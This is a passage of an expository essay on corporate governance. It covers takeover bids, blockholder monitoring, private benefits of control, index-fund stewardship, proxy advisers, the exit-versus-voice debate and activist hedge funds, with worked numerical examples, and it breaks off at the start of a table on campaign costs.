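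A bidder can also negotiate a merger with the board and put it to a shareholder vote. The result binds every shareholder however she votes, so she has no reason to free-ride. But Delaware requires approval by a majority of all outstanding shares, and not voting has the same effect as voting no. A tender offer followed by a squeeze-out avoids this problem, and since 2013 Delaware has let the bidder complete the squeeze-out without a vote if the board has agreed to the merger.

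In practice, the obstacle is now the board rather than the owners. Because of poison pills, a bidder whom the directors reject must persuade shareholders to elect new directors before it can buy the company, so it again depends on the votes of people who seldom read the proxy statement. The managers with the most to fear from Manne's market for corporate control can therefore make a buyer deal with them first.

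### Who gains from takeovers?

Burkart and Panunzi report in their survey that the shares of American target companies rise by 15 to 30 percent when a bid is announced, after adjusting for market movements. The bidder's shares change by between -5 and +5 percent, and the two companies' combined value rises by 1 to 3 percent. Nearly all the gain therefore goes to the target's owners, as one would expect from Grossman and Hart's model.

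However, competition between bidders would produce the same division. If a rival could make our company worth $125 million, he would drive the price up to about $125 even if every owner were willing to sell at $101. Target shareholders do gain more when several bidders compete. Amihud and colleagues also need competition to explain premiums, because a squeeze-out with a single bidder should produce none. In their model, competition can also deter useful bids. If investors expect a contest and the shares trade at $108, a bidder who could raise the company's value from $100 million to $106 million stays away.

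Better support for the free-riding account comes from cases where the problem should be milder. Bidders with a prior stake gain more and succeed more often, and buyers of unlisted companies, which usually have few owners, tend to see their own shares rise. Success rates are much weaker evidence. Hirota and colleagues cite three studies in which between 55 and 74 percent of American tender offers succeeded, but these figures leave out bidders who made no offer because they expected owners to hold out.

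The evidence for Manne's claim is weaker than the gains suggest. Takeover targets are consistently smaller than other companies, but only some studies find that hostile bidders choose badly run ones. A manager may therefore protect himself better by making the company bigger than by running it well. The threat of a bid does seem to affect managers somewhat. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that after states passed laws against takeovers, companies there became less productive, opened fewer new plants and closed fewer old ones. Companies that adopted their own defences showed no such decline, and in some studies they did better afterwards.

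## Does one large shareholder solve the problem, and at what price?

A takeover bidder has to buy control, and most of the gain goes to the shareholders who sell to him. An investor who already owns a large stake and keeps it avoids this problem, because he does not have to pay anyone for the gain on his own shares. A blockholder is a shareholder whose stake is large enough to make monitoring worth its cost. He acts under the condition Olson gave for a member who pays alone, which is that his share of the gain, FV, must exceed the cost, C.

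In the earlier example, a chief executive will cost his company $20 million unless a $2 million campaign stops him. An owner of 30 percent saves $6 million by campaigning, for a net gain of $4 million. The other shareholders save $14 million and pay nothing, but the campaign takes place despite their free-riding.

Like the members of Olson's small groups, the blockholder still does too little. The owners as a group would want any campaign that costs less than $20 million, but he will pay for one only if it costs less than $6 million. If the cost of stopping such an abuse is equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and $20 million, he acts in only 30 percent of the cases in which the group would want him to. Three holders with 10 percent each would do worse, since each would act alone only if the cost were below $2 million.

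Edmans and Holderness (2017), in *Blockholders*, point out that a large shareholder's gain from intervening can depend on either the percentage he holds or the dollar value of his stake. Stopping a $20 million abuse saves the same amount in a small company as in a giant one, so his gain depends on his percentage. A restructuring that adds 1 percent to a company's value is worth more in a larger company, so his gain depends on the dollar value of his stake. In 2015 the investor Nelson Peltz's fund held only 2.9 percent of the chemical company DuPont, but that stake was worth $1.7 billion. The fund would have gained $17 million from a 1 percent rise in DuPont's value and $580,000 from ending a $20 million abuse.

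Large shareholders are common, and a company can have one alongside a great many small ones. In a random sample of 375 listed American companies from 1995, 96 percent had a shareholder with at least 5 percent, and the largest shareholder in those companies held 26 percent on average. In 2012, only 2 percent of the S&P 1500 companies lacked a 5 percent holder. The 5 percent line comes from disclosure law, and Edmans and Holderness know of no theory that supports it.

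### Why would a monitor keep his stake?

A large stake exposes its owner to the risks of one company, so he has a reason to sell some of it. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, or $110 million if someone monitors it at a cost of $1.5 million. An owner of 20 percent gains $2 million from monitoring before paying for it, so he monitors, and his stake is worth $20.5 million after the expense.

If he openly sells half his shares, buyers know he will stop monitoring, because a 10 percent owner gains only $1 million from it. They pay the unmonitored price, leaving him with $20 million in cash and shares. He has lost $500,000 but halved his risk, which may be worthwhile if most of his wealth is in the company. If he can sell before anyone notices, he gets $11 million for half his shares, stops monitoring and keeps shares worth $10 million. He is then $500,000 better off than if he had kept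 all his shares and monitored, even if he does not mind risk. Edmans and Holderness call this cutting and running.

Admati, Pfleiderer and Zechner (1994), in *Large Shareholder Activism, Risk Sharing, and Financial Market Equilibrium*, modelled a market in which investors dislike risk and one large investor can pay to monitor. He does some monitoring even though other shareholders free-ride on it, because he holds a sizeable stake as his part of the market's risk. Under certain conditions, though, every investor ends up with the market portfolio, meaning that his percentage stake is the same in every company, whatever monitoring could achieve there. An investor who can bear 1 percent of the market's risk then owns 1 percent of both badly run and well-run companies, so he has no larger stake where monitoring would do the most good.

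### What does a controlling owner take for himself?

A blockholder with enough votes to control a company can also do what the chief executive did. Private benefits of control are gains that a controlling owner does not share with the other shareholders. If an owner of 30 percent makes the company overpay by $10 million for goods from a supplier he owns, he loses $3 million as a shareholder and gains $10 million as the supplier's owner. Holderness and Sheehan list other methods, including excessive pay and cheap loans from the company, and say the publisher Robert Maxwell apparently used such methods at two large public corporations.

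A larger stake makes such dealings less attractive because the owner bears more of the cost himself. The size of this effect depends on how much value the company loses for each dollar of private benefit he takes, which Rui Albuquerque and Enrique Schroth estimated at $1.76, according to Edmans and Holderness. At that rate, an owner of 30 percent still gains 47 cents on each dollar he takes, and the dealings become unprofitable for him only when he owns more than about 57 percent.

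Private benefits are hard to measure because owners can take only what nobody can prove in court. Economists therefore infer them from prices in two ways.

One way to measure the value of control is to look at the sale of a controlling block. The buyer pays for a share of the company's profits and for the benefits he expects from control, while small investors who buy on the exchange pay only for the profits. The difference between the two prices is the block premium. Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, give the example of Israel Corporation, where the Ofer family bought 53 percent of the shares in 1999. They paid 508 shekels a share, and the shares traded at 363 after the announcement. The family paid a 40 percent premium on 53 percent of the shares, so control was worth about 21 percent of the company's equity.

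The method needs a correction when the buyer will run the company better. Suppose each share in the block is worth $100 under the seller and $110 under the buyer, and control is worth another $10 a share to either of them. The seller will accept as little as $110 a share, and the buyer will pay up to $120. If the seller gets two thirds of the $10 difference, which is about what Dyck and Zingales estimate, the price is $116.67. The exchange price rises to $110, so the premium is only $6.67, a third less than control is worth.

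The other method compares the prices of two classes of shares in one company that pay the same dividends but carry different voting rights. A small shareholder cannot use her votes to enrich herself, but rivals for control might pay for them. If a voting share costs $2 more than a non-voting one, and investors see one chance in five of a contest for control, they expect a vote to sell for about $10 if one occurs. The estimate depends on the assumed chance of a contest, and it covers only companies that chose to issue two classes.

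Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness introduced the block method in 1989. They found that American blocks sold for about 20 percent above the market price. Measured against the whole company, private benefits averaged 4.3 percent of equity, with a median of 1.2 percent and a maximum of 56.2 percent. Dyck and Zingales applied the method to 412 sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000:

| Country | Value of control, as a percentage of equity |
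|---|---|
| Japan | −4% |
| United States | 1.8% (3.5% after the correction) |
| Australia | 2% |
| Average of 39 countries | 14% |
| Israel | 27% |
| Brazil | 65% |

The figure can be negative because an owner can lose more from control than they gain, for example when the company is failing and the owner's reputation suffers with it. The published version, *Private benefits of control* (2004), uses 393 sales and reports the same average and range. Tatiana Nenova's estimates from voting shares put both Australia and Brazil at 23 percent of equity, which is far from Dyck and Zingales's figures for those countries, though they find the two sets of estimates similar overall. The ranking of countries is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

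Private benefits were lower in countries with strong legal protection for small shareholders. They were also lower where more people read newspapers and more companies paid their taxes, and these two factors had the most explanatory power when Dyck and Zingales tested them together with the law. Dyck and Zingales suggest that tax enforcement helps because a tax inspector who checks whether a company sells its oil too cheaply to its owner's other firm is also monitoring the owner on behalf of small shareholders. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the sample has only 39 countries and these institutions tend to occur together.

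In the United States, then, the drawbacks of having a controlling owner look modest, and a new owner often brings a gain. *Negotiated Block Trades and Corporate Control* (Barclay and Holderness, 1991) examines block sales after which nobody acquired the whole company. On average, the shares rose 5.6 percent more than the market would explain, and 33 percent of the chief executives lost their jobs within a year. Since the block usually stayed about the same size, the gain probably came from the change of owner.

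### Can an owner watch too closely?

Even an honest blockholder can do harm by interfering. In *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997) argue that a manager who expects the firm's owners to overrule him has less reason to look for new ideas.

Suppose a manager has an even chance of finding a new project if he spends effort he values at $100,000. The project he prefers would add $10 million to the company's value and give him $300,000 worth of satisfaction from running it himself. Whenever he finds it, there is also a version that would add $12 million and give him no satisfaction. A shareholder can spend $200,000 to learn of that version and impose it.

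| Largest owner's stake | Owner's gain from overruling him | What the owner does | What the manager does | Expected gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100,000 | leaves him alone | searches | $5 million |
| 30% | $600,000 | overrules him | does not search | nothing |

The owner of 30 percent would like to promise not to interfere, but the manager has no reason to believe it, because once he has found a project, the owner gains $400,000 after costs by overruling him. An owner with 5 percent needs no promise, because interfering would cost more than that owner would gain. Dispersed ownership thus works as a commitment to leave managers some freedom. Paying the manager a bonus tied to the company's value may not solve the problem, because Burkart and colleagues show that close monitoring can also conflict with performance pay.

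The argument applies where a company depends on its manager's initiative. It gives no reason to tolerate self-dealing, such as overpaying a relative. *The Effect of a Large Shareholder on Corporate Value* gives a different reason why the best stake is limited in size. Concentrated ownership improves monitoring, but it leaves one investor bearing risk that others could share.

### Do companies with large owners do better?

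Studies disagree on whether companies with large shareholders are worth more. Edmans and Holderness describe several that use Tobin's Q, a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that Q rose with the board's shareholding up to 5 percent, fell between 5 and 25 percent, and rose slightly above 25 percent. Two later studies found no link between Q and the size of outside blocks, and a comparison of majority-owned companies with similar companies under dispersed ownership found no significant difference. But in 18 emerging markets, Karl Lins found that Q was higher where outside blockholders had more votes, especially in countries that protect investors poorly.

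Blockholders may be useful even without a link between large shareholdings and company value. Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn argued in 1985 that each company tends to have the ownership that suits it. If so, companies that need close monitoring tend to have a large owner and others do not, and both kinds can be equally valuable. But blockholders choose stakes that suit themselves, and these may not suit the other shareholders.

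To test whether large shareholders change companies or simply choose companies that already differ, Bo Becker, Henrik Cronqvist and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach used the number of wealthy people in a company's home state as an instrument for who owns large blocks of its shares. They concluded that individual blockholders raise performance and payouts to shareholders and reduce executive pay. This conclusion depends on wealthy residents affecting a company only by buying its shares, which is doubtful because rich states may differ in many other ways. Edmans and Holderness say they know of no credible instrument of this kind.

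They rely more on the fact that nearly every listed company has a blockholder, reasoning that dispersed ownership would be normal if blocks were useless. But a block can also persist because its owner enjoys private benefits, which weakens the argument. Their evidence on specific decisions is better. Companies with outside blockholders tend to pay their executives less, and companies that manipulate their earnings tend to have fewer outside blockholders.

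### The largest holders earn the least from watching

Many of the largest blocks now belong to fund managers who invest other people's money. *Delegated Blocks* (2024) examines whether such managers will hold large blocks and monitor them aggressively when their contracts with investors determine both choices. The incentive to monitor is weakest for the manager of an index fund, who earns only a small annual fee on the fund's assets, even though the fund has a large stake and cannot sell its shares in a company that stays in the index.

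Suppose a manager's index funds own 8 percent of the $50 billion company and charge an annual fee of 0.05 percent. The table shows how much of each of two gains at the company reaches the manager.

| Improvement | Gain to all shareholders | Gain to the funds' investors | Extra fee to the manager each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the chief executive's abuses | $20 million | $1.6 million | $800 |
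| A better result in a major vote | $1 billion | $80 million | $40,000 |

If the investors stayed for ten years, stopping the chief executive would bring the manager $8,000, but the campaign costs $2 million. In the earlier example of a fund with 1 percent of the company, the vote was worth $333,000 to the fund's investors, and the manager would collect about $167 of that a year. A good campaign also does not win him customers, because every rival fund that follows the same index owns the same shares and rises by the same amount.

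Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, concluded that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship (voting and talking to companies) and to defer too much to corporate managers. They estimated that each of the three largest index fund managers spent less than 0.2 percent of its fee income on stewardship. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock (2020), in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance*, replied that index fund managers should be compared with other shareholders, few of whom have as much reason to vote intelligently. A large index manager earns a small fee on an enormous sum, its votes often matter, and it can apply what it learns about one question at thousands of companies.

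In *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance*, Jonathan Lewellen and Katharina Lewellen (2022) estimated that in 2017 the average institution gained $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose by 1 percent, including fees on the new money that good returns attract. The figure ranged from $19,600 for small companies to $307,600 for large ones. In the example above, a 1 percent rise would bring the index manager only $20,000, because its fee is low and matching its rivals' returns attracts no new money.

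The estimates support Kahan and Rock on voting and Bebchuk and Hirst on anything that takes months of work at one company. A few hundred thousand dollars spread across several holdings will pay for a policy on poison pills, but not for someone to trace a chief executive's purchases.

Two studies of American companies near the border between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 share indexes fit this division. Companies at the top of the Russell 2000 have far more index fund money invested in them than the slightly larger companies at the bottom of the Russell 1000. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim found that more index ownership led to more independent directors and fewer poison pills, changes a fund can demand at every company. Cornelius Schmidt and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that more index ownership was associated with acquisitions that investors received less favorably and with more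 chief executives also becoming chairman. Judging those decisions requires attention to the particular company. Researchers dispute how best to use the Russell border, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Since 2025 the largest managers have also had legal and political reasons to do less. An investor with more than 5 percent of a company may file a short disclosure form if it does not seek to influence control. In February 2025 SEC staff said that an investor might lose the right to use the short form by pressing management, for instance by making its support for directors depend on a particular change. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily suspended their meetings with companies. Black had blamed this kind of rule for shareholder passivity in a 1990 paper.

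BlackRock gave its index funds and its actively managed funds separate stewardship teams at the start of 2025. By early 2026 Vanguard had divided its funds between two advisory companies, each with its own team. EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026) reports that blocs that were once predictable, and mostly deferred to boards, have splintered. As with pass-through voting, dividing a block reduces the benefit of studying how to vote its shares. Two blocks of 4 percent together yield half the benefit of one block of 8 percent, and two teams have to read the same papers.

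### Sharing the cost of research

Proxy advisers let investors split the cost of deciding how to vote. If studying one company's ballot costs $5,000, a fund manager with holdings in 4,000 companies would need $20 million a year to do it alone. An adviser that sells the same research to 500 clients can cover its costs by charging each of them $40,000. Mondaq cites estimates that ISS and Glass Lewis together have about 90 percent of the market.

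Regulation created much of the demand for proxy advice. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces it to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to the plan's members. The SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers in 2003, and most advisers came to believe that they had to vote on everything. Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, concedes that the agency contributed by suggesting that fund managers could avoid conflicts of interest by handing their votes to a proxy adviser.

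Researchers disagree on how many votes proxy advisers move. Boards with bad pay plans tend to receive both negative recommendations and negative votes, and would even if no shareholder read the recommendations. Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, allowed for other influences on director elections and estimated that the proxy adviser ISS shifts 6 to 10 percent of the votes. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, compared companies just above and just below a performance cutoff that ISS used to decide which pay plans to examine closely, and found that a negative recommendation lowered support for executive pay by about 25 percentage points. The second study has the better design, but it covers advisory votes on pay in 2010 and 2011, when these votes were new to shareholders.

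Cheap advice can make the collective decision worse. Suppose nine funds with equal stakes vote on a question. Each is right 65 percent of the time if it does its own research, and an adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Each fund does better by buying the advice, but if all nine follow it, the vote is right 70 percent of the time, whereas a majority vote based on nine independent judgments would be right about 83 percent of the time. The funds' own research is a public good, and the adviser gives each fund a reason to stop doing it. Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko developed this argument in a 2019 model of firms that sell information to voters.

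The advisers' political opponents have a different complaint, that the advisers use their position to promote social and environmental aims. Daly says they can influence companies "without having to buy a single share of stock." In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down 2020 SEC rules that treated their advice as a solicitation of votes. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling regulators to reconsider the rules on proxy advisers, enforce the antifraud laws against them, and examine whether fund managers breach their duties by following recommendations based on diversity or environmental goals. A Texas law requires advisers to disclose when a recommendation rests partly on non-financial factors, but a court has blocked it until trial.

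Glass Lewis will stop offering its standard voting policy in 2027 and tailor its advice to each client. Mondaq reports that JPMorgan will stop using proxy advisers and rely on its own staff with AI tools, and that Wells Fargo has dropped ISS for an internal platform.

More separate judgments would be better if each rested on real research. But a manager who earns $800 a year from stopping a $20 million abuse has little reason to pay alone for research it used to share with 500 others. Daly wants fund managers to reconsider how they vote, including the assumption that they must vote on everything. A manager paid a few hundredths of a percent of assets would spend least by voting less often or following the board.

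## Is selling the shares a form of oversight?

An owner who finds a campaign too costly can sell. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, by selling the shares or no longer using the product, while voice means trying to change the agent's conduct from within by voting, complaining or suing. Hirschman asked how the managers of a declining firm, organisation or state learn of the decline in time to reverse it.

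Hirschman thought economists had focused mostly on exit and political scientists mostly on voice. He argued that easy exit can drain away the people who would have complained. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed for its freight. The shippers with the most reason to protest switched to lorries, and the railway, which could rely on public money, was hardly hurt by losing their business. Similarly, when a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality, and who would have fought hardest to improve it, are often the first to move their children to a private one.

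He still wanted some customers to leave rather than stay and argue, but not all of them. If they all left at the first disappointment, a firm would fail before it could fix the problem. Exit works best when some customers are alert and others inert, because the alert ones warn the managers by leaving, and the inert ones keep buying, which gives the managers time to respond.

In Hirschman's account, loyalty is an attachment that keeps a member from leaving as soon as a better alternative appears. This allows time for voice to work, especially if the member thinks he has some influence. But his complaint carries more weight if he could still leave, so loyalty helps most when it delays exit without ruling it out.

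### The Wall Street walk

Shareholders are seldom loyal enough to a company to stay and argue with its managers. Selling instead is so common that it has its own name, the Wall Street walk. For the owner of 100 shares it is the obvious choice, since it takes a minute rather than the hours needed to complain.

A shareholder who sells takes no revenue from the company, unlike a customer who cancels a telephone contract or stops using an AI product, because another investor buys her shares. The sale affects managers only if it lowers the share price, which can reduce their own wealth, attract a hostile bidder or make it more expensive to raise new capital. Selling also protects the seller only if she gets out before other investors learn what is wrong, because after that the price already reflects the loss.

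The older complaint is that easy selling weakens monitoring. The law professor John Coffee argued in *Liquidity versus Control* (1991) that institutional investors value liquidity, the ability to sell quickly without moving the price much, and so hesitate to take on a role that ties them to one company. Amar Bhide added in *The Hidden Costs of Stock Market Liquidity* (1993) that American securities law encourages this reluctance. The ban on insider trading, for example, reassures small investors, but it also means that a large owner who joins the board and learns the company's secrets may lose the freedom to sell. Coffee and Bhide had in mind cases like the earlier example, in which the owner of 20 percent gained $500,000 by quietly selling half his shares and ceasing to monitor.

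### How can a threat to sell discipline a manager?

Selling shares may act as oversight because a manager who fears the sale may behave better. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) models a large shareholder who cannot intervene but has private information about the company and may sell based on it.

In a simplified version, a company has a million shares worth $100 each. The manager can start a pet project that would lower the value of each share by $10, and investors in general would not find out for two years. He values the project at $150,000. He owns 40,000 shares and will sell 30,000 next year and the other 10,000 after investors find out.

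1. **With nobody watching,** the project costs him $10 on each of the last 10,000 shares, or $100,000. He starts it.
2. **Add an informed holder** with 100,000 shares, who will learn whether the manager has started the project. He also has one chance in four of needing cash and selling for that reason. Other investors can see that he has sold but do not know why.
3. **The price falls on a sale.** Suppose investors see one chance in five that the manager has started such a project. The holder then sells in 20 percent of cases because of the project and in another 20 percent because he needs cash. A sale therefore means that the odds of a project are even, and the price drops to $95.
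4. **The holder acts in his own interest.** If there is a project, he prefers $95 in cash to a share worth $90. If there is none and he does not need cash, he keeps his $100 share.
5. **The manager reconsiders.** With the project, he gets $95 for each of the 30,000 shares he sells next year. Without it, he gets $98.75 on average. The difference comes to $112,500, which brings his total loss from the project to $212,500, and he drops it.

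Selling gets round the free-rider problem because the informed holder keeps all of the $5 a share he saves by selling early, whereas an owner who pays for a campaign shares the gain with every other shareholder. Managers' fear of his sale protects the small shareholders without their having to act or organise.

The threat works only if the manager has shares or a bonus whose value depends on the price before the truth comes out. The holder must also sometimes sell for reasons other than bad news. If investors knew that he never did, the price would fall straight to $90 when he sold, and he would gain nothing. So the liquidity that Coffee and Bhide blamed helps to make the threat believable.

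Admati and Pfleiderer also found that better information can weaken the threat of selling. If the holder knew that this particular project would cost only $3 a share, he would rather keep a share worth $97 than sell it for $95, so the manager could go ahead without the holder selling.

The threat of selling can even do harm when everyone sees what the manager has done but only he and the large holder know how much it matters. Suppose a restructuring adds either $2 or $10 to the value of each share, an acquisition destroys either $2 or $10, and investors think the small and large effects are equally common. The holder again has a one-in-four chance of selling to raise cash. The table shows the average change in next year's price.

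| What the manager does in public | True effect per share | Without an informed holder | With an informed holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring, small gain | +$2 | +$6.00 | +$3.60 |
| Restructuring, large gain | +$10 | +$6.00 | +$8.40 |
| Acquisition, small loss | −$2 | −$6.00 | −$3.60 |
| Acquisition, large loss | −$10 | −$6.00 | −$8.40 |

The holder's trading brings each price closer to the truth, but its value as oversight depends on how it affects undecided managers. If a restructuring costs any manager about $150,000 in effort, one whose restructuring would produce a large gain will go ahead regardless. One with a small gain would earn $200,000 on his shares without the holder but only $128,000 with him, so he no longer restructures. With acquisitions, the undecided managers are those whose deals would do the most damage. A manager who values such a deal at $300,000 would lose $280,000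 on his shares without the holder and $352,000 with him, so he drops it. The holder's trading therefore deters harmful acquisitions but also some useful restructurings.

### Prices that reward long-term investment

Exit may also discourage managers from cutting research to make this year's profit look better. In Edmans (2009), *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, small shareholders judge a company by its published earnings, which are free, while a blockholder has enough at stake to justify the expense of investigating further.

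Suppose a research project would raise the value of each share from $100 to $103 but reduce this year's profit. Low profit is equally likely to mean that the business is failing and worth only $90 a share. Investors who see only the profit figure will pay $96.50, so a manager who plans to sell shares next year does better to skip the research and keep the price at $100. Now suppose a blockholder finds out why the profit fell, and sells if the business is failing or if he needs cash, which happens one time in four. If he sells, the price falls to $92.60, and if he keeps his shares, it rises to $103. A manager who invests can then expect an average price of $100.40, slightly more than if he had skipped the research.

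When the business is failing, the blockholder saves $2.60 a share by selling. On 100,000 shares that is $260,000, enough to pay for an analyst, but on 100 shares it is only $260. This argument assumes that people who own no shares cannot easily bet against the company, since otherwise they could profit from the same research.

In a later model, Edmans and Gustavo Manso showed that having several blockholders can strengthen discipline through selling even though it weakens intervention. Owners who cannot coordinate each leave campaigning to the others, but they also compete to sell first on bad news, which puts more of that news into the price. Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis (2021) add in *The Wall Street Stampede* that mutual funds, whose investors can withdraw their money at any time, react strongly when an informed blockholder sells, so managers have more to fear from that sale.

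### What happens when shares become easier to sell?

A threat to sell that works never has to be carried out, so researchers cannot count such threats. They instead study events that made shares easier or harder to sell for reasons unrelated to any one company. In 2001, for example, American exchanges finished switching from prices in sixteenths of a dollar to prices in cents, which cut the smallest price step from 6.25 cents to 1 cent and made many shares cheaper to trade. Financial crises make shares harder to sell.

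Bharath, Jayaraman and Nagar (2013), in *Exit as Governance*, used both kinds of event. Companies with larger blockholdings lost more value than others in the crises and gained more when prices switched to cents, particularly if the manager's own wealth depended heavily on the share price. This is good evidence because the two events push in opposite directions and the theory predicts the link to managers' wealth. It is less conclusive about the mechanism, because cheaper trading also makes it easier to build up a stake and intervene. *Blockholder Exit Threats and Financial Reporting Quality* finds that company accounts are more reliable where the threat of exit is stronger, again especially where managers' wealth is tied to the share price.

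Edmans, Vivian Fang and Emanuel Zur studied hedge funds, which can choose between the two methods. The funds were more likely to take large stakes in companies whose shares traded easily. After buying such a stake, though, they were more likely to file the short disclosure form for passive holders. Share prices rose when the funds filed this form, and the companies' operating performance later improved, especially where the shares were easy to sell. The three researchers concluded that liquidity is good for governance overall.

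Back, Li and Ljungqvist (2013), in *Liquidity and Governance*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, greater liquidity makes a large investor who already has a block more likely to sell it than to intervene. They tested this with three separate sources of change in liquidity and four measures of blockholder activism, and found that greater liquidity harms governance on average.

Both studies find that an existing blockholder intervenes less when the shares are easier to sell, so Coffee and Bhide were right about that step of their argument. But Back and colleagues measured only activism, while the hedge fund study also attributed improvements at companies to new blocks and passive stakes. The funds may not have caused all of those improvements, because a fund that picks companies about to recover would see their performance improve without disciplining anyone.

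Institutional investors report both talking to management and selling shares. Joseph McCahery, Zacharias Sautner and Laura Starks surveyed 143 of them for *Behind the Scenes* (2016). In the previous five years, 63 percent had held direct discussions with a company's management, 49 percent had sold shares because they were dissatisfied with performance, and 39 percent had sold because they were dissatisfied with governance. Most treated talking and selling as complements and tried talking first. Investors who worried less about liquidity intervened more intensively. The institutions that answered a survey about governance probably care more about it than those that didn't.

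### Who cannot make the threat?

The threat of selling works only if other investors believe the seller is well informed. When someone sells 100 shares in a company with 500 million, other investors learn nothing and the price does not move. Many small owners selling together can move the price, but they are usually reacting to news it already reflects. Dispersed principals can therefore escape a bad agent by selling, but they seldom discipline the agent that way.

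An index fund has the opposite problem. It holds enough shares for a sale to matter, but it cannot sell a company that stays in its index. The largest shareholders of most big American companies therefore have only weak motives to press management for changes, and they cannot back up that pressure by threatening to sell.

Other fund managers can sell but may be reluctant to. Dasgupta and Piacentino (2015), in *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, show that the threat to sell is less credible when managers compete for investors' money. A manager who sells a large stake on bad news reveals that he chose a bad company, and his clients may move to a rival, so he may keep the shares instead. Managers with more of their own money in the fund oversee companies better through the threat to sell, since they bear more of the loss from holding on.

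### Selling shares in a company that harms others

The investors discussed so far care only about money. Some investors also sell because a company pollutes or makes weapons, hoping to change it. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares this kind of exit with voice in a model where investors give some weight to harm to other people.

Suppose the $50 billion company could spend $100 million to stop polluting a river, which would spare the people downstream $200 million of damage. It has 500 million shares, so the cleanup would cost 20 cents a share. If some owners sell in protest, others will buy, though they may want a small discount for holding more of one company than they would like. The sale changes the company's decision only if that discount exceeds 20 cents a share, and a larger discount also makes the shares more attractive to buyers.

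A shareholder who sells her 100 shares has almost no effect on any of this, so even if she cares a great deal about the river, she has little reason to join a mass sale, whether or not the sale would work. If she instead votes to clean up the river and her vote is decisive, she pays $20 and prevents $200 million of damage, which she would want even if she cared only slightly about others. Her chance of deciding the vote is one in 1.5 million, as in the earlier example, so her vote prevents $133 of damage on average. If she values a dollar of harm to others at one cent, her vote is worth $1.33 to her. This is small, but about 10,000 times what her vote was worth when she cared only about her own wealth, and it may help explain why some small shareholders vote at all.

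Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voice achieves the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are socially responsible, whereas exit does so only if everybody is significantly socially responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit is more effective because the responsible minority would lose every vote, but neither method generally achieves the best outcome.

The case for voice therefore depends on what most shareholders want. In 2026, participants in Vanguard's voting programme chose its environmental and social policy for only 12 percent of their assets, which suggests that a responsible majority cannot be taken for granted. Some of the others may care about these questions but dislike that particular policy. Voice also requires a question on the ballot, and getting one there would be harder if the SEC rescinded Rule 14a-8.

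### Who votes after the unhappy owners have sold?

Exit also changes who is left to vote, and Hirschman had a similar worry about exit from schools. *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2024) models shareholders who disagree about a proposal and can trade before they vote on it.

Suppose a company must choose between a large immediate payout and a long research programme. Half the owners are patient and the other half want money soon. The table shows what a share is worth to each group, depending on which plan they expect the company to choose.

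| Plan expected to win | Worth to patient owners | Worth to impatient owners | Who buys | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | $96 | $100 | impatient owners | payout wins |
| Research | $110 | $98 | patient owners | research wins |

Whichever plan shareholders expect to win the vote does win, because people who expect to lose sell to people who expect to win. Two identical companies can therefore end up with different owners and different plans, and one may choose the payout even though research would have been worth more, on average, to its original owners. Easier trading makes this more likely and also lets holders with extreme views buy more shares. Levit and colleagues find that cheaper trading can therefore leave shareholders worse off on average, although in their model it always benefits them when there is no vote.

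The share price does not reliably show which outcome shareholders prefer. It reflects the view of the owner who is only just willing to hold the shares, whereas shareholders' overall welfare depends on the average owner, who feels more strongly. The price can therefore fall after a vote that benefits shareholders as a group. Because selling shares disciplines managers through the price, it gives them a fair warning when investors agree on what they want and have learned that the company is worth less, but a poor one when investors disagree about what the company should do.

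Levit and colleagues also consider leaving the decision to the board. Even though they assume that directors don't serve themselves, the board does better than a vote only if it follows the wishes of the people who own the shares after trading. Those who sell also benefit, because buyers pay more when they expect the board to follow their wishes.

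## Do activist funds watch managers on everyone's behalf?

An owner who sells shares in a poorly run company passes its problems to the buyer, and some buyers look for such companies. An activist hedge fund buys a minority stake in a company it thinks could be better run, presses the managers to change course, and aims to sell at a higher price. Hedge funds raise their money mainly from wealthy people and institutions, and can put far more of it into one company than an ordinary mutual fund would. Coffee and Palia (2015) describe a school of thought that sees these funds as the natural champions of dispersed shareholders.

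### How a campaign makes money

A typical campaign runs as follows:

1. The fund finds a company whose shares look cheap because of something an outsider could change, such as a losing division, idle cash or a weak chief executive.
2. It buys shares on the exchange without announcing its plans, usually between 5 and 10 percent of the company.
3. Once it owns more than 5 percent, it must file a public form, Schedule 13D, that states its holding and its aims. Since 2024 it has had five business days to do so, instead of ten days.
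4. It asks the managers to adopt its plan.
5. If they refuse, it threatens to nominate directors. If they still refuse, it runs its candidates against the board's.
6. It sells its shares when the price reflects the change, or when it gives up.

*The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (Gilson and Gordon, 2013) reports the cost of each stage of a campaign, using Nickolay Gantchev's study of 1,164 campaigns between 2000 and 2007. The average stake in that study was 8 percent. Suppose a fund buys a stake of that size in a $1 billion company for $80 million. The table shows how far the share price must rise to cover the fund's average costs.

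| Where the campaign ends | Total cost | Rise in price needed |
|---|---|---|
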